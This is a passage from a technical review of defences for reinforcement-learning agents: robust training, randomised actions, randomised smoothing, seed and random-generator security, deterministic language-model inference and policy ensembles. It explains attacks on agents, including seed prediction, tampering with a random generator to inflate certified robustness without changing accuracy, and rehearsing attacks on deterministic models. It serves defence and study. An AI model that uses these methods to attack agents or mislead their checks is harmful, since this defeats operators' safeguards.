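| HalfCheetah | 7,117; −660 | 3,632; 3,028 | 5,766; 2,485 | 6,157; 4,806 |

The combination did best under attack on all four robots. Alternating training alone did poorly on Ant, which has 111 inputs and so gives an attacker many ways to exploit an uneven network. Memory alone did not help much either, and a recurrent HalfCheetah agent without robust training fell to −886.

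The penalty cut unattacked return by almost half on HalfCheetah, and to 1,436 on Hopper at the largest weight tested. Even then, the penalty alone did not make policies as robust as alternating training did.

### Why robust policies often perform worse

An agent trained only for the worst case can end up robust but bad at its task. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared such training with ordinary PPO on the same four robots in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. Worst-case training lowered the return without an attack by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah.

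In the earlier three-state example, some loss was unavoidable because the attacker could show the agent any state. Li and colleagues consider perturbations that never change which action is best. The same policy is then best with or without an attacker, so any loss must come from the training. They argue that a strong attacker makes many promising but still fragile policies score terribly. Training improves a policy in small steps, so it can't get past these low-scoring policies to better ones, and it settles on a mediocre policy that is hard to attack. In one of their small examples, about a third of starting policies got stuck.

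To fix this, they train against a milder attacker, which looks for the largest change in the policy's action probabilities instead of the lowest return, and mix in some ordinary training. On Walker2d, the resulting agent scored 4,732 without an attack and 2,699 under the worst of six attacks, compared with 4,875 and 997 for an agent trained with the 2020 penalty. The differences on Hopper were small.

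In these tests, stronger attacks also reduced the apparent benefit of the 2020 penalty. The penalised Walker2d agent scored 2,775 under Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack available when the method came out, but a later attack, PA-AD, brought it down to 997. An undefended agent scored 336, so the penalty still helped, but much less than the original results suggested.

The strength of the attack during training matters too. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Schott, Gherbi and colleagues found that agents trained against perturbations of one fixed size coped with that size but not with much smaller or larger ones. Varying the size at random helped, and adapting it to the situation helped more.

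The adaptive method limits the attack so that the agent can still earn its return under the strongest attack plus a set share α of the gap between that and its return without an attack. Suppose the agent could expect a return of 100 from some state without an attack and 20 under the strongest one. With α = 0.6, the attacker may use the largest perturbation that still lets the agent earn 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. This perturbation might be close to zero on a narrow bridge and large in an open field. Of the values tested, 0.6 worked best, and the agent did better than those trained with fixed or random perturbation sizes, both with and without an attack. The experiments covered only HalfCheetah, with three training seeds per setting.

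Operators also have to decide how much weight to give robustness. Most methods keep this weight fixed throughout training, after trying several values. Andam and colleagues instead set a minimum for the worst-case return, and their algorithm raises the weight when its estimate of that return is below the minimum and lowers it when the policy meets the minimum. Operators must also choose the perturbation budget, and a budget that suits one robot or training algorithm may not suit another. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) proposes calculating how large a perturbation the policy can withstand in each state from the loss of return that the operator can tolerate.

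### Sampling actions to avoid interception

Robust training of this kind does not protect against an opponent who predicts where the agent will go without altering its observations. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which is worth 10, or route B, which is worth 8. An opponent can wait on one route, and an interception reduces the robot's payoff by 12. The opponent knows the robot's policy but must choose a route before seeing which one the robot takes.

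| What the opponent does | Robot always takes A | Robot takes A or B with equal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 |
| Waits on A | −2 | 3 |
| Waits on B | 10 | 3 |

Always taking the better route guarantees a payoff of only −2. Choosing each route with equal probability guarantees an average of 3, but when nobody attacks it averages 1 less than always taking the better route. No other mix guarantees more, because an opponent can do more damage by waiting on whichever route the policy favours.

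If the opponent turns up on a share q of trips, always taking A earns 10 − 12q on average and the even mix earns 9 − 6q, so the mix is better when q is above 1/6. A cautious operator may prefer the mix even when attacks are rarer, because it halves the chance of an interception.

The operator can get some protection without mixing evenly. A robot that takes A with probability 0.75 earns 9.5 when nobody attacks and at least 0.5 whatever the opponent does. Each 0.1 of probability that the operator moves from A to B, up to the even mix, raises the guaranteed minimum by 1 and lowers earnings without an attack by 0.2.

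### Entropy with a minimum reward

In the route example, the operator knows what an interception costs. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, considered operators who don't know what the adversary wants or can do. They assume that the adversary knows the policy and the agent's current state, and they look for the least predictable policy that still earns enough. The problem is to maximise

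Σ_s n(s) H(π(· | s)), subject to an expected return of at least E_min,

where n(s) is the expected number of visits to state s and H is the entropy of the action probabilities there. Entropy is relevant because it gives a lower limit on how many yes-or-no questions an adversary needs, on average, to identify the action. The even mix of routes has an entropy of one bit, so it takes one question.

Their simplest method mixes the best deterministic policy with a completely random one. If the best policy earns E* and the random one earns E_rand, the random policy's share is

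β = (E* − E_min)/(E* − E_rand).

For the delivery robot, E* is 10 and E_rand is 9. If the operator requires 9.5, β is 0.5, which gives route A a probability of 0.75.

In tasks with many states, this method gives up some reward unnecessarily because it forces the agent to visit every state that the random policy would visit. A second method requires some randomness only in the states the agent reaches. In one test, it achieved an entropy of 6.82 at an expected reward of 25.57. The first method's results suggest it would have reached only about 6 at that reward. An operator can also restrict the randomness to states where an adversary could attack, so that the agent always takes the best action elsewhere.

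Later work refined what the entropy should measure. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) maximises the entropy of the agent's whole path while ensuring that the agent completes a task. This avoids rewarding a policy for choosing at random between two actions that lead to the same place. The paper also proves that the 2006 problem is convex, contrary to what Paruchuri and colleagues had believed, so standard methods can solve it efficiently. Total entropy can grow without limit on patrols that never end, so *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2022) maximises the average entropy per step.

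These methods need a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which a neural network policy usually lacks. But *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proves that adding an entropy bonus to the reward, a common technique in deep reinforcement learning, produces the same kind of policy. An operator can therefore adjust the bonus until the average return reaches the required minimum.

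### Why more entropy can mean less safety

Entropy measures how hard an action is to guess, but not how much the policy loses when an opponent guesses correctly. Suppose the delivery robot gains a third route, C, which is also worth 8 but crosses the same bridge as A. Choosing among all three with equal probability raises the entropy from 1 bit to 1.58, but an opponent on the bridge now intercepts two trips in three, and the guarantee falls from 3 to 0.67.

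A predictable policy can also be the safer one. If an interception on B lowers the reward by only 2, always taking B has an entropy of 0 and guarantees 6. The even mix of A and B still guarantees only 3, because an interception on A does as much harm as before.

Maximising the guarantee directly makes more sense when the operator can estimate the adversary's options and their costs. *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2007) does this for an agent that commits to a set of probabilities which its adversaries observe before they act. Entropy is more useful when such estimates aren't available.

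A policy that maximises entropy subject to a minimum reward also reveals what its owner values. Chirra and colleagues give the example of rangers whose patrols could show poachers where the animals are. They prove that an observer who knows how often the agent takes each action in each state can use a standard method to recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This holds for any minimum above what a completely random policy earns. Lowering the minimum makes the agent's choices more even, but better options still get higher probabilities. Someone who sees the delivery robot take A on three trips out of four can tell that A is worth more.

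### Adding noise to a single decision

Adding noise to the inputs defends against altered observations, as robust training does, but it comes with a proof of robustness that doesn't depend on the details of the network. The method, randomised smoothing, began with image classifiers. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label.

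Let pA be the probability of the most common answer under this noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image of size less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixels.

The formula follows from two bounds. A change of size B can lower the top answer's probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − B/σ) and raise the runner-up's to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + B/σ). These bounds are equal when B = R.

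With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, R is only 0.13. For an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs, a Euclidean distance of 0.64 is equivalent to changing every input by about 0.0038, just under one brightness step in an 8-bit image. More noise increases R only if the network can still recognise the noisy images.

For an agent, this radius covers one decision. It can show that a particular action won't change, but an episode may contain hundreds of decisions, and if the proof fails at one of them, it guarantees little about the return.

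### From one decision to a whole episode

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) explains that the classifier's proof also fails when the attacker can adapt during the episode. The proof relies on the attacked images having the same Gaussian distribution as the clean ones, only shifted. This holds for a single image because the attacker picks one change in advance.

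An attacker can respond to the noise over several steps. Suppose an agent makes two decisions. The attacker leaves the first observation alone and watches the action. The attacker then uses the whole budget on the second observation to make matters worse only if the noise caused a mistake in the first action. The size of the second change therefore depends on the first draw of noise, so the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution.

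Kumar and colleagues repair the proof for a method they call policy smoothing. At each step the agent adds one fresh draw of Gaussian noise to its observation and acts on the result, without taking a vote. Their budget B limits the square root of the sum of the squares of all the attacker's changes over the whole episode. The attacker may spread the changes evenly across steps or make them all at once.

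They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then consider every possible combination of game and policy that reaches a given score with a given probability. In the worst of these, an attacker who adapts can do no more harm than one who spends the entire budget on the first number of the first observation. This simple attack again only shifts a Gaussian distribution, so the original argument applies. If the smoothed policy reaches a given score with probability p when nobody attacks, it still does so under attack with probability at least

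Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For example, an agent that wins 95% of games without an attack will win at least 74% if B equals σ, and at least 36% if B is twice σ. These bounds hold even if the attack changes individual actions.

The same formula guarantees a minimum average return. Suppose an agent scores 0, 1 or 2, reaching at least 1 in 95% of episodes and 2 in 80%. Its average return is 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75. If B equals σ, the two probabilities fall to 0.74 and 0.44 at worst, so the average is at least 1.18.

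The tester has to estimate these probabilities by running the agent. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes, which by their formula gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. For an agent that won 95% of its test games, this margin lowers the guarantee at B = σ from 74% to about 70%.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point, adding noise during training as well. In CartPole and Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average was higher than undefended agents' average under an actual attack. The smoothed agents also did much better than their guarantee when the researchers attacked them, but that attack may have been weak.

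The guarantee scales poorly to long episodes. The results were much less useful for a full game of Pong than for a single point, which takes about 100 steps. The budget helps explain this. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by one brightness step has a size of 84/255, or about 0.33, and the total over 100 frames is about 3.3. To cover this attack with B equal to σ, the agent would need noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would make the picture unrecognisable. Robust training kept the Pong agent's score at 21 under attacks that changed every frame by one brightness step per pixel, though without a proof.

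### What the proof assumes about the noise

The guarantee requires Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation for every input value, and each draw must be independent of the others. The attacker may know the weights, the true state and all the noise so far, but must choose each perturbation before the agent draws the noise for that step. An attacker who can predict the next draw, for instance from a leaked seed, can choose a perturbation knowing exactly what input the network will receive, so the guarantee no longer holds.

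The proof also assumes a limit on when the attacker can act. In the experiments, each frame stayed in the agent's input for several steps with the noise it first received, and the attacker could alter it only when it arrived. An attacker with access to the agent's memory could also alter frames later, which the proof does not cover.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes an earlier method, CARRL, whose guarantee does not depend on random noise. CARRL computes the lowest value the network could assign to each action at any observation within the budget, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Kumar and colleagues point out that such a guarantee concerns the network's own estimate of the return, which may be wrong, whereas theirs concerns the reward the agent actually receives.

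Training can raise the guaranteed return of a smoothed policy. Li, Panda and Xiang trained agents to avoid variable returns as well as low ones. This generally improved the guarantee, especially for large attack budgets, but too much caution eventually lowered it.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of defence depends mainly on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can alter observations, robust training is usually the best place to start, because it can withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the policy. Input noise is worth adding if the operator needs a provable minimum reward, episodes are short and the attacker's realistic perturbation budget is no more than about σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Action sampling is the natural choice if the opponent acts in the same environment and must choose its move before seeing the agent's. It is a poor defence against altered observations,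 because a perturbation can change the action probabilities.

A robustly trained policy may keep most of its return under attack only because that return was low to begin with. In tests by Li, Lv and colleagues, an Ant agent trained purely for the worst case lost less than 4% of its return under attack, while one trained with the 2020 penalty lost more than half. But the penalised agent still earned 2,355 under attack, compared with 1,648 for the other. An assessor should therefore compare actual returns with and without an attack, not just the percentage lost. Testing at half and twice the attack budget used in training will show whether the policy has specialised to that budget.

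A policy that samples its actions can have high average entropy and still be exploitable. The randomness may be in states where nobody can attack, or between actions that make no difference to the opponent, or the policy may be almost deterministic at the few moments that matter. Sampling can also occasionally draw a dangerous action, such as steering off a bridge, even if the average return stays acceptable. Restricting the randomness to safe alternatives would avoid this.

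For input noise, the assessor should first check the guarantee at a realistic budget. If the guarantee is no better than the lowest possible score, the proof adds nothing, and the assessor should judge the noise by how the agent performs against real attacks. If the noise alone lowers the return below what the operator can accept, σ is too large for the task. The assessor should also ask how many attempts the attacker gets, because a policy that wins 74% of games under attack will probably lose at least one of the next five.

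## Keeping random choices unpredictable: seeds and generators

An operator who relies on action sampling or input noise needs random numbers that outsiders can't reproduce. Machine-learning libraries often don't supply them, because their developers have prioritized speed and repeatable experiments over secrecy.

### From a seed to a sequence

A pseudo-random number generator stores a number called its state. Each time a program needs a random number, the generator updates the state by a fixed rule and computes its output from the result. The seed sets the initial state. Many generators use a rule that D. H. Lehmer introduced in 1949, the linear congruential method:

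X_{n+1} = (aX_n + c) mod m.

Here a, c and m are fixed numbers, and "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m.

Suppose a is 5, c is 3, m is 16 and the seed is 7. Then 5 × 7 + 3 is 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16. Repeating the calculation from 6 gives 1, and the next numbers are 8, 11 and 10. If a policy chooses left and right with equal probability, the program might choose left whenever the number is below 8. The agent then goes left, left, right, right, right, and anyone with the seed can work this out before the first move.

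An opponent without the seed can try all 16 seeds. After the agent has gone left, left, right, only seeds 7 and 0 fit its moves. With seed 0 the fourth move would be left, so when the agent goes right, the opponent knows the seed is 7 and can predict every later move.

Real generators have much larger states and reveal less of them. PCG64, the default in the numerical library NumPy, updates a 128-bit state by Lehmer's rule, then scrambles it and outputs 64 bits, as Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson explain in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023). But the same search works on any generator with few enough possible seeds. On average, an action reveals no more bits about the seed than the entropy of the policy's choice, so an opponent needs about 32 choices between two equally likely actions to identify a 32-bit seed, or about 68 if the policy chooses one of the two actions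 90% of the time. The opponent also needs the policy's weights and observations to calculate the probability of each action.

### How opponents find the seed

A fixed seed is the easiest to find. If the released code contains one, every copy of the product makes the same draws, and an opponent can read the seed from their own copy. Even without reading the code, they may notice that the agent makes the same "random" choices after every restart.

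Seeds taken from the clock are also easy to guess. In 1999, the online card room PlanetPoker used shuffling software from ASF, which had published its shuffling code to show that the game was fair. Arkin, Hill and colleagues (1999) read the code and found that it seeded each shuffle with the number of milliseconds since midnight.

There are about 2^226 ways to order 52 cards, but a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4 billion of them. The seed was the number of milliseconds since midnight, which left 86.4 million possibilities. Arkin and colleagues cut these to about 200,000 by synchronising their clock with the server's. In Texas Hold'em, each player sees their own two cards and then three shared ones, with several rounds of betting still to come. Their program generated the shuffle for each possible seed until it found one with those five cards in the right positions. There are about 312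 million ways to deal five cards in order, so a wrong seed would rarely match.

The matching shuffle revealed every other player's hand and all the cards still to come. It also showed the server's time more precisely, so the program could work out each new shuffle in under a second. ASF changed its method after hearing of the attack. This seed controlled the environment, but an opponent could search for an agent's action seed in the same way, using the agent's observed actions instead of cards.

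Clock seeds are still in use. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes one in TensorFlow Federated, a library for training a shared model on many participants' computers. The server adds random noise to the model's updates to hide each participant's data, and it seeds this noise from its clock. If a malicious participant can narrow the server's start time to a 10-second window, microsecond precision leaves 10 million possible seeds, or about 23 bits, to search offline. At the speed of the 1999 poker program, which tested about 2 million seeds a minute on a home computer, the search would take about five minutes. The server also derives each round's seed from the last by a fixed rule, so finding one seed reveals the later ones. The same calculation applies to any agent that seeds itself from the clock, if an opponent knows roughly when it last restarted.

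A seed can also come from too small a range. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) studied programs that generate an image from a text prompt and random starting noise. The reference version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a popular model, picked its seeds from between 0 and 100,000. Other programs accepted longer seeds but created the noise with PyTorch's CPU generator, which uses only the lowest 32 bits. The researchers recovered about 95% of the seeds for images that people had shared online, taking around 140 minutes for each at about half a million seeds per second. An image contains far more information about its seed than a single action does, but a long record of actions could make up for this.

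An opponent can predict some generators from their output alone, even if the seed is long and secret. Prabhu and colleagues note that attackers can recover the state of the Mersenne Twister, a very common generator, by watching its output. The state consists of 624 numbers of 32 bits each, and an attacker can calculate it from 624 complete outputs in a row. Someone who sees only actions learns much less from each draw, but because the generator's update rule is linear, about 20,000 choices between two equally likely actions would in principle be enough.

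### Defaults in machine-learning software

Prabhu and colleagues surveyed how popular libraries generate random numbers and where the seed comes from if the user doesn't set one.

| Software | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors, Philox on graphics processors | Operating system, but the clock on some Windows systems |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system |
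| JAX | ThreeFry | None: the user must supply one |
| Keras | That of the library it runs on | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| Keras, TensorFlow's own version | TensorFlow's | A number from 1 to 1 billion |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system |

The survey is inconsistent about PyTorch. Its text limits the clock seed to 32-bit Windows, whereas its summary of defaults lists Windows in general.

The seed range in TensorFlow's version of Keras is about 30 bits. At the speed Mächtle and colleagues reached, an attacker could search it in just over half an hour. The operating system is a much better source of seeds, but even a good default doesn't help if a developer has overridden it with a fixed number.

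None of these libraries has its own cryptographically secure generator, one whose future output nobody can feasibly predict from its past output. NumPy, for example, gets its seed from a secure source but uses it in a generator that isn't secure.

To fix such problems without rewriting the libraries, Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, which replaces insecure random functions while a program is running. If a call to a random function doesn't specify a generator, RNGGuard supplies one with a seed from the operating system, and it uses a cryptographic generator where the numbers protect private data. In tests on PyTorch, calls that each produced 1,000 numbers took less than 0.01 milliseconds longer, which made most of the functions 46% to 112% slower. One pass through the data in ordinary training took 22 seconds instead of 15. In training that added noise for privacy, the overhead was 16.5%,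 but it rose to 650% when RNGGuard also ran statistical tests on the numbers during training. A deployed policy typically needs only one draw per action, so the basic protection would add almost no delay.

### Predicting the draws and controlling them

An opponent who knows the random draws can prepare for the agent's actions, but one who also controls the draws can choose those actions. For example, the earlier policy goes left, goes right or waits with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attacker fixes the random number u at 0.95, the agent always waits. An operator who checked only the weights and observations would find nothing wrong, because the attack changes neither.

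Dahiya and colleagues edited NumPy's random number generator to attack randomised smoothing, the method described earlier that adds Gaussian noise to an input to prove that small changes can't alter the result. To produce a normally distributed number, NumPy takes a 64-bit integer and uses eight of its bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one for the sign and the rest for the position within the slice. The most damaging attack made the sign always positive.

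In a test of the attack on 500 small photographs, the calculated safe radius was more than 1.5 times the correct value for 28% of the images that kept the same label, and for one image it was 81 times too large. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

Dahiya and colleagues say that their attacks pass NIST's standard randomness tests, but their results are mixed. The version that overstated the radius by up to 81 times failed several of the tests every time on samples of a million bits. Two milder versions, which overstated it by at most 18 and 6 times, were hard to detect on samples of up to about 100,000 bits, but also failed often at a million. NIST's recommended minimum for the tests that detected them is only 100 bits. A standard test on 5,000 of the final Gaussian numbers detected the 18-fold version but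 not the 6-fold one.

Statistical tests can detect some manipulation if the sample is large enough. They can't show whether an opponent knows the seed, because the numbers are the same either way. The unaltered PCG64 generator passed NIST's tests, even though it isn't cryptographically secure.

Attackers may also tamper with a generator just to make it predictable. Dahiya and colleagues give the example of Dual EC DRBG, which the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard in the 2000s. It contained a back door that let the agency predict its output, and a widely used encryption library made the generator its default. A secret seed would not have protected the library's users. To guard against tampering, operators need to control where their software comes from, for instance by accepting only packages with a valid digital signature.

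### Repeatable environments and sticky actions

If the environment is also predictable, an entire episode can repeat exactly. The Atari simulator used in many of the experiments described earlier originally started every game in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how well an agent could score by exploiting a deterministic environment. The paper's program, the Brute, records the action sequences it has tried and their scores. It then replays the best sequence, occasionally making a random change to look for a better one. It has no general rule for acting in new situations, yet in two of five games it scored about twice as much as a DQN agent.

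Machado and colleagues then introduced sticky actions. At each step, the simulator has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence has 20 moves, each different from the one before, the probability that all 20 are carried out on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

| Game | Brute, repeatable | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, repeatable | DQN, sticky actions |
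|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The Brute's scores fell sharply, while the DQN agent's barely changed because it could see what had happened and respond. Random starting positions are a weaker remedy because the game is still deterministic after the start, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute continue to do well.

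Sticky actions became the default in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning. But *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that many papers still used an older method, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps at the start.

A memorised attack on a frozen deterministic policy works like the Brute. Operators can rarely add sticky actions to the real world, but testers can turn them on in a simulator. If a recorded attack then stops working, it probably depended on exact repetition. If a newly trained opponent still wins with sticky actions on, the policy has a more general weakness. The simulator's random choices also come from a seed, and an opponent who has it knows in advance which actions will stick and can memorise a sequence that allows for them.

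### Language models at temperature zero

Many language-model agents have a temperature setting, a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. At temperature zero, the program instead takes the highest-scoring token. This should make the agent deterministic, but in practice it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces most of the variation to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny,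 but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one scores highest, and every later token is then based on different text.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

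The effect is larger for agents, which act over many steps and use tools that may also vary. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 software problems. When one agent attempted the whole set ten times at temperature zero, the share of problems it solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

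This variation is not a dependable defence. At the point where the Feynman answers first diverged, an opponent who guessed the usual continuation would have been right 99.2% of the time. That token had about 0.07 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The variation also depends on the server's load, which an opponent might be able to influence by sending requests.

Engineers have been working to remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimisation. Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the approach. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%.

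Deterministic inference has seen limited use because it reduces throughput. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single request that needed exact repeatability could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. In January 2026, the paper described it as largely confined to debugging and verification.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, faster method. It keeps most of the standard calculations but always runs them on batches of the same size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. The server processes each prompt separately, so other users' prompts can't affect that step. The method produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's approach. It works best on busy servers, because on quiet ones most of each batch is padding. According to *Vosti* (2026), the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can also change an answer.

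CoRun also works at temperatures above zero. Each request has its own seed and generator state, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer regardless of what else the server is doing. Zhao and colleagues guarantee this only for the same hardware, software and server configuration.

Deterministic inference makes it easier to prepare an attack. At temperature zero, an opponent with the weights and a matching server can rehearse a conversation in private and expect the real agent to reply with the same tokens. At higher temperatures, they also need the seed, so an operator who turns on deterministic inference should treat each request's seed as a secret. Deterministic inference also lets the operator replay an incident exactly, which is very useful for an audit.

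### Seeding a deployed policy

An operator who wants a policy's choices to stay unpredictable can follow these steps.

1. Take at least 128 random bits from the operating system for each seed. Operating systems collect unpredictable physical events, such as the timing of key presses and hardware signals, and use them to produce secure random numbers. Programs can get these from /dev/urandom on Linux, from BCryptGenRandom on Windows, or through Python's `secrets` module on either.
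2. Feed the seed to a cryptographic generator and check that the software uses all of it. A 128-bit secret is no better than a 32-bit one if the library discards the rest. Prabhu and colleagues found only one cryptographic add-on for PyTorch, and its developers had not updated it since 2021, so it may be easier to generate the numbers outside PyTorch and pass them in.
3. Use a fresh seed for every episode, and replace it regularly during long ones. Each seed should come directly from the operating system. If the program calculates it from the previous seed, one leak exposes all the later episodes. Copying a running program also copies its generator's state, so each copy needs a new seed before it acts.
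4. Keep the action seed separate from the training and environment seeds, so that publishing one doesn't reveal the others.
5. Encrypt the seed before storing it, with a key that lets the agent's computer write the record but not read it. Keep the seed out of ordinary logs and error reports.

If an agent makes a few decisions per second, its operator can use a simpler arrangement and request a new random number from the operating system for each decision, which leaves no seed to steal. To allow an audit, the operator would have to store these numbers and protect them as carefully as a seed.

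### Audits and reproducible research

An auditor may want to check that the agent drew its actions at random and that nobody changed the record afterwards. Before the episode, the operator can give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the seed, a short code that is easy to calculate from the seed but infeasible to reverse. After the episode, the operator reveals the seed, and the auditor checks that it produces the same hash. The seed must be long, because anyone with the hash could find a 32-bit seed by trying all 4 billion possibilities.

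A dishonest operator could still try many seeds and commit to one that produces convenient actions. To prevent this, the auditor can supply a second random number after receiving the hash, and the program can combine the two into the seed it uses.

The auditor also needs the weights, the observations and the exact software. Even then, small rounding differences may change a replay, as they do with language models, so it helps to record the action probabilities and the random number at each step. If the probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the number was 0.70, the auditor can confirm, without running the network again, that the agent should have gone right.

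Old seeds should go to the auditor, not the public. Suppose an opponent learns from an old seed that the random number was 0.60 when the agent went left. They then know the probability of going left was above 0.60. Thousands of such records would help them build a more accurate copy of the policy.

Keeping seeds secret conflicts with reproducibility, since a seed that lets a colleague repeat a run also lets an opponent repeat it. The developers of JAX put reproducibility first by making users supply every seed. Prabhu and colleagues point out that this leaves security to users who may know little about it. Opacus, a library for differentially private training, instead has a fast, insecure mode for development and a secure one for the final training run and deployment.

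Operators can separate the two uses in a similar way by publishing only the seeds of experiments. For the deployed system, they can publish average results over many episodes with fresh seeds, which others can check statistically without repeating any single episode. The conflict is harder to avoid during an incident, because an engineer may need the current seed to find out what went wrong, but anyone who obtains it can predict the agent's next moves. The operator should therefore switch the agent to a new seed before unsealing the old one.

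## Ensembles and mixtures of policies

An operator with a secret source of random numbers can randomise over whole policies as well as single actions. The term "ensemble" is used for both random and non-random combinations of policies. An averaged ensemble, which is not random, runs all its members on each observation, adds up their scores for each action and takes the action with the highest total. A mixture draws one member at random and uses only that member's action.

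### One decision or a random draw

An averaged ensemble is still a deterministic policy. If f_i(x) stands for the scores that member i gives for observation x, an ensemble of M members acts on

F(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_M(x).

The gradient of F is the sum of the members' gradients, so an attacker with all the weights can run PGD on F as if it were a single network. Testers have not always done this. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes early tests in which Strauss and colleagues attacked ensembles of ten image classifiers using either the average of the members' gradients or the gradient of one member, which may point in a direction that hardly affects F.

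Averaging helps when an attack only just fools one member, because the others outweigh it. It can also make an ensemble less robust than any of its members. Suppose an attack on one input makes member 1 prefer a wrong action by 3 points, while member 2 still prefers the right action by 1. The total favours the wrong action by 2. If the same happens on a second input with the members swapped, each member fails on one of the two inputs, but the ensemble fails on both. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that averaging therefore has no worst-case guarantee, even if every member is robust. A mixture can never be less robust than its worst member.

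Averaging continuous actions can also combine safe actions into an unsafe one. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average steers straight into it.

Some designs combine averaging with a random draw. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train each classifier on a different subset of the input features and use a random subset of the classifiers for each query. They designed this for attackers who don't have the weights and have to probe the system, so they measure success by how many queries an attack needs. An attacker with the weights can search offline, so the number of queries is irrelevant.

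### Two policies and three attacks

Suppose a warehouse robot has two policies. Policy A relies on a camera and policy B on a laser scanner. The robot receives a reward of 10 if its policy works and 0 if an attack defeats it. The mixture uses each policy with probability 1/2. The attacker knows these probabilities but can't see which policy was chosen.

| Attack | Policy A | Policy B | Mixture, on average |
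|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alter the camera image | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Alter the scanner readings | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Alter both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker can alter only one sensor at a time, each policy alone guarantees 0 and the mixture guarantees 5. If the attacker can alter both, the mixture also guarantees 0. If the attacker can alter both on only one trip in five, the mixture guarantees 4.

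The gain also disappears if the attacker knows which policy will act. They can then alter the camera image when A acts and the scanner readings when B acts, so the robot earns 0 every time. If the draw leaks on only some trips, the guarantee falls in proportion, as it did with the leaked coin tosses in the matching game.

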